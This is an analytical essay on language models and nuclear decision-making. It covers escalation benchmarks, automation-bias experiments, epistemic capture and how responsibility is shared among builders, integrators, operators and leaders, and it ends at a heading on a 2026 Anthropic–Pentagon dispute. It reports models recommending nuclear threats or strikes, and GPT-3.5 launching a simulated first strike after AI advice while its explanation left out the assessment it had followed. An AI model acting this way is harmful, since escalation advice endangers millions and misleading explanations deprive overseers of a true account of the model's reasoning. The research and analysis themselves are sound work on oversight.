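In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models thousands of single questions instead of running a few long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether extra sentences raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses.

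In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A single average would misrepresent Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest rates of both nuclear use (1.9%) and no escalation (58%).

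These rates look far too low to fit with Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts a game as soon as a model crosses a threshold once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The observed figures were 64% to 86%, so most of the gap must have other causes. In Payne's games, a model played a role and could be losing to an opponent that kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked it isolated questions. A real crisis unfolds over time, like the games, but staff who use a language model to draft options would probably ask it something closer to the benchmark's questions.

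The benchmark's most useful finding is that the models were often inconsistent. All five runs of an escalation prompt produced the same answer only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for DeepSeek that figure was 42%. The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so a deployed system could be more consistent. But turning the randomness down would mostly hide the problem, because the system would then give the same one of several nearly tied answers every time. In the false-warning case, the people on the call would have time to ask only once, and they wouldn't know whether a second attempt would have ranked a nuclear response lower.

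Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the framing. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and the models sometimes cited national doctrine in their reasons. The difference would still matter if planners used such a model to simulate an enemy's reactions, because some enemies would look much more dangerous than others for reasons nobody could inspect.

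To test framing, the team added two sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together they increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. A truthful prompt in the false-warning case would mention a threat to national survival and a decision due by minute 17. It would combine the framing that raised nuclear recommendations in three of the benchmark's models with the kind of deadline under which GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply in Payne's games.

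The five options left out much of what real advisers say, such as "wait for the radars" or "call Moscow". When the team offered "none of the above" in a small sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine existing options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark also has no human baseline. Experts might be just as inconsistent if asked about the same scenario five times, so the 43% shows only that one answer from a model doesn't reliably predict its next.

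Both studies build on wargames from 2024. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly. In the other, by Lamparth and colleagues, models playing a US–China crisis could be more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models in the 2026 studies were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released successors, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But researchers have found the sensitivity to wording in several generations of models. For example, Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt makes them reason in Japanese instead of English.

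### Would anyone ask a chatbot?

AI Frontiers argues that research like this addresses the wrong danger. It says no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement, because leaders are confident in themselves and voters would punish any who proposed it. It adds that an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs, that there is no training data on nuclear war, and that a study of more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related procurement requests found none for nuclear decisions.

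This argument is good evidence that a government won't let a chatbot launch missiles, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot won't influence the people who do. Shanahan points out that language models used to define a problem or analyse a mission can amplify the effects of other inputs to nuclear decisions. If a planner uses a model to cut twelve options down to three, it can affect the president's choice even if the president never consults it or knows that it exists.

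Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from AI Frontiers, which describes a documented tendency for leaders to "lock in" on the first ideas that enter the room. It notes that officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the frantic early days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but had time to discard them. A president with seven minutes to decide doesn't have that time. If the first ideas are the ones that survive, the person or AI system that drafts them influences the decision without having any authority over it.

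The reply still depends on language models being used in work that informs nuclear decisions. There is little public evidence that they are used this way for nuclear options. A military version would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which might make it better or worse than the commercial models. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each configured system separately.

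### Two kinds of over-reliance

Bad advice does harm only if people accept it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong alert or a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that people sometimes over-rely on a system even when the evidence they have contradicts it.

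Launching in the false-warning case would be an error of commission. It might follow from an error of omission if the software merged the satellite and radar data into one assessment without showing that the radars had not yet detected anything, and nobody thought to ask.

The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that should have told friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. These failures led to human ones. The units routinely defaulted to the automated settings, so the machine's classification stood unless somebody overruled it.

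The Patriot case is less clear-cut than a textbook example of automation bias, because the crews had little time and faulty equipment, and it isn't obvious what a more sceptical operator would have checked. It does show that an organisation, as well as a person, can rely too much on a machine, because someone had decided in advance which answer would stand if nobody objected. A nuclear conference call also has a default, even if no one has written it down. People on the call may assume that the president will launch unless someone raises a doubt, or that the president will wait unless the radars confirm the attack, and these assumptions would lead to different outcomes from the same information. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Army and Navy air-defence incidents with accidents involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They look for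 remedies in training, design and procedures rather than relying on the operator's vigilance alone.

### Identifying aircraft in seven seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or completely obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in development.

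People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they presumably switched more often when it disagreed.

The share of people who switched their answers after AI advice rose and then fell with familiarity with AI. About 20% of those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched, compared with 25% of those with a bit more and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and because familiarity wasn't randomly assigned, other differences between the groups may explain them. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since changing your answer after good advice is sensible.

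People in this experiment were most likely to switch their answers when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, who had more influence than a well-tested algorithm. They preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training, but they did not defer to machines in general.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 demographically similar members of the public from the earlier experiment. The cadets did better, even though armies train people to act quickly and to use the systems they are given. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken machine and more likely to look at the tool's indications of confidence.

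This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two existing groups. West Point had made humans and machines the theme of its academic year, and 45% of the invited cadets responded. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets are "probably not representative of the average military right now". They also aren't the people who would be on a nuclear conference call, most of whom finished their education decades before language models existed.

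### A machine that recommends a first strike

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, reports the experiment closest to the false-warning case. Tao showed 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators for each. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

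In the fifth round, the indicators suggested a fairly low risk. But participants with AI support also saw an assessment, which Tao had written in advance, that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. For one group, the AI had been reliable in all four earlier rounds, while for another it had made an obvious mistake in one of them. A third group had no AI.

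| Group | Launched a first strike |
|---|---|
| AI reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI had already failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34. With groups this small, the difference between reliable AI and no AI could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the study tested only one scenario.

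The design also leaves some doubt about whether the result is bias. Participants had reason to trust Tao's AI after it gave four correct answers in a row. However, it supposedly based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that they could read for themselves, so it added no new evidence. Anyone who moved from "low risk" to "launch" because of it was counting the same indicators twice. A more serious gap is that no group had a human adviser. Tao acknowledges that people might have followed a credible human expert just as readily, in which case the experiment measured deference to advisers of any kind.

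Tao also put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the same exercise. Neither launched in the final scenario without AI advice, but with advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Those models are old and there were only ten runs in each condition, but the result is relevant to any system in which one model summarises another's output. The second model might repeat the first one's error, making it look as if two models had reached the same conclusion independently.

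### What makes people check

In Tao's study, the group that had seen the AI fail behaved like the group without AI. One visible mistake was enough to make people read the indicators again. Better software would give people fewer mistakes to learn from. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

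This creates a trade-off for nuclear warning. Filtering software that cut false alarms tenfold would be an improvement, but it would give officers a tenth as much practice at doubting the machine. Simulated failures could supply the missing practice, as Tao recommends, but engineers would need to keep them well away from live displays, since NORAD's 1979 alarm began with a simulated attack.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more optimistic and thinks automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This and Lyell and Coiera's finding can both be true, because they concern different kinds of experience. An officer who has spent three years with one excellent system may learn only that it is reliable, and miss the understanding of how AI fails that comes from working with many systems.

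The experiments provide limited evidence about time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn did not test it by itself because they consider it well established that time constraints increase automation bias. Their harder rounds, in which both the available time and the visibility of the aircraft could vary, raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points for AI advice and 4 for human advice. Pressure seems to have made people rely more on advice from either source. Tao gave everyone the same 105 seconds, so that experiment could not compare time limits. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn of a related problem, that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Someone with seven minutes to decide could check one report far more carefully than thirty.

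One popular remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this in every round and still changed their answers fairly often, but no group saw the advice first, so we can't tell from the experiment whether committing early helped. On a conference call, this would mean asking the warning officers for their reading of the raw data before anyone showed them the software's assessment. That seems easy to do, and it would at least leave a record of any disagreement.

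Another remedy is to have the system explain itself. None of these experiments tested whether explanations make people rely less on a machine, and the explanations themselves may mislead. In Tao's test, GPT-3.5 launched nine times after the alarming AI assessment, and in five of those cases its explanation left out the assessment and cited dangerous-looking warning data instead. Reading that explanation would have made an officer more confident but less well informed.

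### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when evidence suggests the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgement instead.

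The nuclear equivalent would be software that correctly reports a sensor fault to people who are already convinced an attack is coming. After weeks of growing crisis, a message that the satellite had probably misread sunlight on clouds might sound to them like wishful thinking. An officer trained to be suspicious of AI could dismiss it and feel justified.

Leaders' self-confidence seems less reassuring than AI Frontiers suggests, because a leader who would never defer to a machine that recommended a launch might also ignore one that recommended waiting. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done better in practice were slightly less likely to change their answer.

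For this reason a general instruction to distrust AI would be a mistake. Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust his new satellite system in 1983 when it falsely showed incoming missiles, but he would have been wrong to distrust an equally new system that correctly showed none. People need to know roughly how often a given system is wrong and in what circumstances, and nobody has good figures on either for nuclear warning.

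### When the machine supplies the beliefs

Officers can guard against automation bias by comparing the machine's output with something else, but Shanahan worries about a situation in which they have nothing to compare it with. In his 2026 remarks, he accepts that the most advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias, but he thinks they also bring "something more insidious", which he calls *epistemic capture*. This is part of his broader concern that AI will shape what commanders believe to be true.

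The difference is easiest to see with a false warning. Suppose the software reports an attack and a general accepts the report without looking at the radar data. That is automation bias, and a more careful general would have avoided it. Now suppose she does check. She reads an intelligence summary describing the movement of enemy missile trucks, an assessment that the enemy leader is preparing to strike, and a comparison with past alarms showing no match with any known fault. All three documents support the warning, but language models drafted them from overlapping sources, and an error in one has spread to the others. Although the general checked conscientiously, her understanding of the situation still comes from the machines.

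Training people to question a recommendation would do little about this, because the beliefs they would use to question it come from the same source as the recommendation. Similarly, one sensor is a poor check on another that has the same fault. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Shanahan's earlier warning that AI that merges many data sources "may create false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' awareness.

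Epistemic capture is a plausible worry, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. The closest test is again Tao's experiment, in which the reliable AI's assessment raised people's own estimates of the danger as well as their willingness to launch. This happened after four interactions, even though participants had all the underlying data on one screen. A commander who had read AI-written summaries every morning for a year would have less to compare them with. But a staff that reads summaries by several different models might do better than one that relies on a single team of analysts. The risk depends on whether anyone keeps and consults a separate source of information.

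### From a survey to a head of state

No experiment will measure how presidents respond to a false nuclear warning. Tao says automation bias might be weaker in reality than in his survey, because the stakes would make people more careful and senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. He says it might also be stronger, because of stress, more complicated systems and years of good experience with them. We can't tell from the survey which effects would be larger, so the threefold increase in launches he found shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

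Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification for their experiment because fairly junior personnel do it, not officials in the White House. The experiment is a reasonable, if distant, stand-in for a warning crew classifying something on a screen under time pressure in the first four minutes. It is much weaker evidence about a president deciding at minute 17 whether to kill millions of people.

The president also probably won't see any machine output, because an AI-generated ranking would reach the call as a general's briefing. Horowitz and Kahn found that a highly trained human adviser changed more minds than a well-tested AI. If that holds for presidents, advice that started in software could become more persuasive when a general delivers it, and the president's scepticism about AI would offer no protection.

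The experiments are also limited because they test people one at a time, while several people assess a nuclear warning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning officer, the head of Strategic Command and the president each have Tao's 31% chance of accepting a false assessment. If they judged independently, all three would accept it about 3% of the time. If the second and third treated the first person's acceptance as confirmation, the figure could approach 31%. The number of people in the loop therefore matters less than whether each of them examines different evidence.

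Researchers could test this on the people who do the job. Shanahan argues that exercises and wargames are crucial because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Organisers could feed a false AI assessment into a practice conference, use a plausible human assessment as a control, and record who objected and when. They could also include a correct assessment that participants would be inclined to reject. We would learn more from a few dozen such exercises with real warning officers than from another survey of the public, although the military would probably keep the results secret.

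## How responsibility spreads across builders, integrators, operators and leaders

Suppose the president in the false-warning case orders a launch at minute 17. No Russian warheads detonate around minute 27, when the first are expected. By then American land-based missiles are in the air and nobody can recall them. Investigators later find that a single machine-learning model processed both the satellite and radar data, so one fault made the two sensors appear to agree.

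Six people or groups stood between that model and the launch. The table gives a plausible version of what each controlled, knew and could have done. A real inquiry might find otherwise, because contracts and secrecy rules would affect who knew what.

| Actor | Controlled | Knew | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and design of the model | Its average error rates; perhaps not that it would process nuclear warnings | Disclosed its limits or refused this use; nothing during the alarm |
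| Systems integrator | Which data went through the model and what the screens showed | That satellite and radar data shared a model | Used separate models, or displayed each sensor's own reading |
| Testing authority | Whether the system entered service | The test results and what the tests left out | Tested both sensors together, or refused approval |
| Warning officer | The confidence level reported by minute 4 | What the screen showed and how past alarms had looked | Reported low confidence or asked for the raw data |
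| Senior adviser | How the president heard the warning and the options | The officers' assessment and the software's ranking | Described the doubts and recommended waiting |
| Head of state | The order | That two systems agreed | Waited, since submarines could still retaliate |

The integrator knew the most about the flaw but had finished work years earlier, and nobody on the call could have told the president about it. The president, who could have stopped the launch, knew the least about how the warning was produced. On the illustrative figures for a severe crisis, knowing what the integrator knew would have cut the president's confidence that the attack was real from 99.9% to 91%.

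### The case for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea that machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. It starts from the common view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

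A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to the company, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. He uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

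Unlike the lift, the warning system probably wouldn't keep learning in service, because its designers would have good reason to stop it: earlier test results would be little guide to a model that had since changed. But Matthias also points out that neural networks are black boxes even to the people who build them. Engineers can test how a network behaves, but they can't look up what information it contains or lacks. The developer in the false-warning case could know the model's average error rate and still not know that it would fail that night.

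Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and in a footnote he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, the same remedy that governments now offer for nuclear weapons. He rejects this because the program was meant for places without an expert, and a clinic that had one would not need the program. Nuclear warning has plenty of experts, but they have too little time to check, which makes their approval worth less in much the same way.

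*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had disclosed the risk, or if the machine had learned to behave in ways they couldn't predict. The commanding officer didn't control the machine's choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

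Most of this fits the false-warning case badly, because there the model misreads data and a human then decides whether to attack. Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but said a version of it remains whenever the human relies crucially on an AI's earlier decisions. His example is a fighter pilot whose cockpit software labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot can still be held responsible.

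Sparrow leaves this open. The answer seems to depend on what else the pilot could reasonably have done, and a pilot who hesitates may die within seconds. A president who hesitates risks losing the silo-based missiles and much of the command network, but the submarines survive. The president therefore has a better alternative to trusting the software than the pilot does, which makes trusting it harder to excuse.

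Sparrow suggests that weapons of mass destruction are wrong partly because the people who use them don't take responsibility for which particular people they kill. If he is right, a nuclear launch would fail his standard even if every sensor worked and no computer were involved.

### Commanders who accept the risk

According to Sparrow, the armed forces prefer to hold the officer who deploys a weapon responsible, because that officer accepts the risk that it will go wrong. An artillery officer, for example, knows that some shells will land off target and is still responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept a version of this view in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They think a commander with enough knowledge and training can be blamed for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that kills civilians, because the commander should have known better.

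The artillery officer both chooses the gun and orders it to fire. In the false-warning case, different people made these two choices, possibly a decade apart. An official approved the model for the warning system, perhaps under an earlier president, and the president on the call inherited it. The argument therefore supports blaming whoever approved the system despite knowing its limits, but it gives little reason to blame the president for the software. It does not affect the president's responsibility for the decision to launch.

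In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. This is convincing for the warning officer, the general and the president, who have defined duties and know whom they answer to. It is less convincing for a software company, which works under a contract and has no commander.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of high office. Presidents have arguably made this bargain already. The arrangement guarantees that somebody is responsible, and it might make a president ask hard questions about the warning system in peacetime. But accepting responsibility doesn't give a president the missing knowledge of how the system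 might fail. A president who takes the blame for a fault that nobody could have found is accepting liability, as an insurer does, more than admitting wrongdoing.

Others argue that a gap in blame would not be so bad. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we already know what reasonable care means for AI. They also worry that engineers would end up setting the standard by which others judge them.

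The comparison with bridges is even weaker for nuclear warning. Engineers have learned from many bridges, including ones that fell down, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Most of the people a mistaken American launch would kill live in Russia and have no say in how much risk is tolerable. Still, Simpson and Müller are right that finding a culprit would be very little comfort after an accidental nuclear war. Closing a gap in blame is therefore worthwhile mainly if it makes such a war less likely.

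### Too many hands, and the nearest pair

Blame can also disappear when several people deserve some of it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as *the problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before AI, but they argue that AI makes it worse by adding more contributors and making the outcome harder for any of them to foresee.

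In the false-warning case, the developer might disclose an accurate error rate, and the integrator might use one model for both sensors because maintaining two would cost more. The testers might check each sensor thoroughly but separately, as the test plan requires. The officer would then report what the screen shows, the general would pass on the report, and the president would trust the general. Every step would be defensible or only slightly careless, and everyone could point to somebody else whose job was to catch the error.

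Matthias worried about harm that nobody had enough control to prevent, but here several people could have prevented it with modest effort. Each may deserve a little blame, but their small lapses don't add up to blame that seems proportionate to millions of deaths. An inquiry that looked for one guilty person would probably fail or pick someone unfairly.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human nearest to an automated system unfairly takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar case, in which an Uber test car in automated mode ran over a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. They criticise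 the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control, which drew attention to the operator on board.

In the nuclear case, the warning officer is the obvious candidate for blame. Stanislav Petrov was reprimanded even though he was right about the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so an officer who was wrong could hardly expect better. However, *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes an incentive that seems to let operators avoid blame by deferring to the machine. An operator who wrongly overrides it will be blamed personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI.

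If the nearest human always absorbed the blame, accepting the software's advice would offer no protection. Whether it does probably depends on whether the organisation treats following the software as following procedure. The Uber operator's job was to supervise the car, so relying on it looked like negligence. A warning officer whose procedure is to report the software's confidence level would seem obedient for relying on it. That officer would be safest from blame repeating the software's answer, but nuclear commanders need officers who will speak up when they doubt it.

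The president might also be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Promising that a human will always decide ensures that there is someone to blame, even if that person did not understand the warning. But unlike a test driver, a president can order changes to the warning system during years of peace. A president who never asks how the system works therefore has weaker grounds for objecting to blame when it fails.

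### The integrator nobody blames

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They tell developers what users need, teach users what the outputs mean, and decide how the system will work alongside older sources of intelligence. Public arguments about military AI tend to focus instead on the companies that make it and the commanders who use it. Hardly anyone notices integrators when they do their job well, and when something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error".

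Neither label fits the false-warning case. The model performed within its published error rate, and the officer read the screen correctly. The mistake was to run data from two supposedly independent sensors through one model and then present their agreement as confirmation. That was an integration decision, and an inquiry that interviewed only the developer and the officer could miss it.

Müller and colleagues also compare what developers, integrators and users usually understand, across ten areas from the choice of data to plans for emergencies. They rate developers as generally lacking awareness in five areas, including the politics of the setting where people will use the system. They rate users as weak in three, all of which concern understanding the system's outputs and purpose, and integrators as weak only in emergency response, an area where developers are also weak. The ratings are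 based on experience of working with and advising mathematicians and AI experts, not on measurement. If they are roughly right, the two groups who know the technology best are both unprepared for an emergency in which it fails.

Integrators often lack the power to insist on their recommendations, so it would be wrong to assign them most of the blame. Müller and colleagues note that politicians and senior officers can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. Integrators also have very few users to test a system on, and those users change with each government. An integrator who asked for two separate models but was refused because of the cost would have known about the danger without controlling it. Whether they deserved blame would depend on how hard they had pushed and whether anyone had recorded the request.

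Even identifying the integrator can be hard. In the American military, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office appears to lead integration, but individual services and intelligence agencies have their own integrators. A warning system that combines satellites, radars and intelligence might have several integrators, none of whom is responsible for how the parts behave together.

Müller and colleagues add that advice on whether to go to war is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A missile warning is an exception, since everyone would know within 30 minutes whether warheads had landed. A prediction that an enemy will attack next week is much harder to check. If it leads to a pre-emptive strike, the strike destroys the evidence, and the people who built the system may never learn that the prediction was wrong. So the actors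 behind a prediction system could escape both blame and correction more easily than those behind a warning system.

### Which gaps the case opens

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four gaps with different causes. All four appear in the false-warning case, to different degrees.

The *culpability gap*, the one Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, arises when harm occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. In this case, if the integrator hid the shared model or the testers skipped a joint test to meet a deadline, ordinary blame applies to them. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody had imagined the fault, no one is to blame for the false warning. But the president still chose to launch when waiting was possible. People will disagree about whether that was excusable, as they would have in 1980, and AI has little to do with their disagreement. The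 gap is therefore only partial, mostly affecting blame for the false belief and, to a lesser extent, blame for the launch.

*Moral accountability* means being able to explain your reasons to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. The general has the same problem on the conference call. If the president asks why the officers believe the attack is real, the general can repeat a confidence level but can't explain what it is based on. The duty officers in 1980 could explain their doubts in a sentence, because the screens showed missiles but the sensor readings were blank.

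*Public accountability* is the accountability that officials owe to a public forum, such as a parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing that automation in government shifts discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and are hard to scrutinise. Official secrecy already made nuclear decisions hard to scrutinise, and AI adds commercial secrecy. A nuclear war might also destroy the forum, so nobody can count on the kind of parliamentary inquiry that would be reasonable to expect after a welfare system fails.

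The fourth gap is in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realise they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to act on it. An engineer who thinks of the model as a general image classifier may never ask what happens if it misclassifies a missile plume.

This last gap matters most because it opens years before the alarm, when there is still time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that five people review the system before any crisis, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the shared fault. All five would miss it about 1% of the time. If each relaxes because four others are checking, and the chance falls to 20%, all five would miss it about a third of the time. Blaming someone afterwards would help only if the prospect of blame had made the reviewers more careful.

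### Tracking, tracing and seven minutes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is a theory of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. The theory applies to the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, whereas most definitions focus on whether the person who approves an action has enough time and information. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

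The first is *tracking*, which means the whole arrangement of people and software must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant people's reasons. The software doesn't have to understand those reasons, because the humans can. In the false-warning case, everyone involved, including the president, has an overwhelming reason not to retaliate against an attack that isn't happening. An arrangement that tracked this reason would behave differently depending on whether the radars had independently confirmed the attack or their data had merely passed through the same faulty model. The arrangement in this case reports "two systems agree" either way, so it fails to track the reason.

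The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to pass two tests. First, they must know enough about what the system can and can't do. Second, they must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does, and be able to live up to that role. The integrator may pass the first test. The president passes at least part of the second, since everyone knows who is responsible for a launch. But nobody in the table clearly passes both.

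A government could satisfy tracing too easily by appointing a well-informed official who signs a statement accepting responsibility for the warning system but is absent during an alarm. That official would meet both tests on paper but have no influence at minute 12. Tracking is meant to prevent this by requiring the whole arrangement to respond to the facts during the alarm, and the two conditions are much stronger together than apart.

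Neither condition covers time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues address it by extending meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. They distinguish *inherent* time pressure, which missile flight times impose, from *induced* time pressure, which an organisation creates when it makes people keep up with a machine.

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced pressure with reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Israel's use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. Unnamed sources said that the number of proposed targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by how many they produced, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. Amoroso and colleagues treat these accounts as allegations, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on the details. An institution can reward only approval even when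 the person deciding has the formal power to refuse.

They doubt that AI will save any time in nuclear warning. A very accurate system can still be wrong in a particular case, it will make some mistakes that no human would, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. With so much at stake, somebody has to verify its output. If the software saves four minutes, as in the earlier example, but takes five minutes longer to check than the old system did, the president has one minute less.

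This argument is right to count the time spent checking, but it doesn't show that checking uses up the time AI saves. Officers had to check the older systems too, so only the additional checking counts against the saving. Some of it could also happen in parallel, with one team examining the raw sensor data while the general briefs the president. Exercises could measure whether AI saves time on balance. The usual argument for speed mistakenly counts the minutes saved and leaves out the checking.

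Amoroso and colleagues propose that a human using a decision-support system must be able to assess whether the machine's perceptions are true, form a considered judgement about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. They see the human above all as a fail-safe who catches errors the machine can't. The president in the false-warning case can foresee the effects of a launch but can't assess whether the machine's warning is true. It would be better to give someone else on the call that job, along with access to the separate sensor readings and the authority to interrupt.

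*AI In The Line Of Fire* illustrates what happens when nobody has that job. In its fictional crisis, an AI adviser recommends a nuclear demonstration strike with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and an escalation risk of 14.2%. The decimals make these figures look like measurements. The ministers debate whether a machine can understand the moral weight of its advice, but none of them asks where the numbers came from.

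### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The table suggests that the developer could have refused to let anyone use its model for nuclear warning, but a 2026 dispute showed how hard it can be for a supplier to set such limits.

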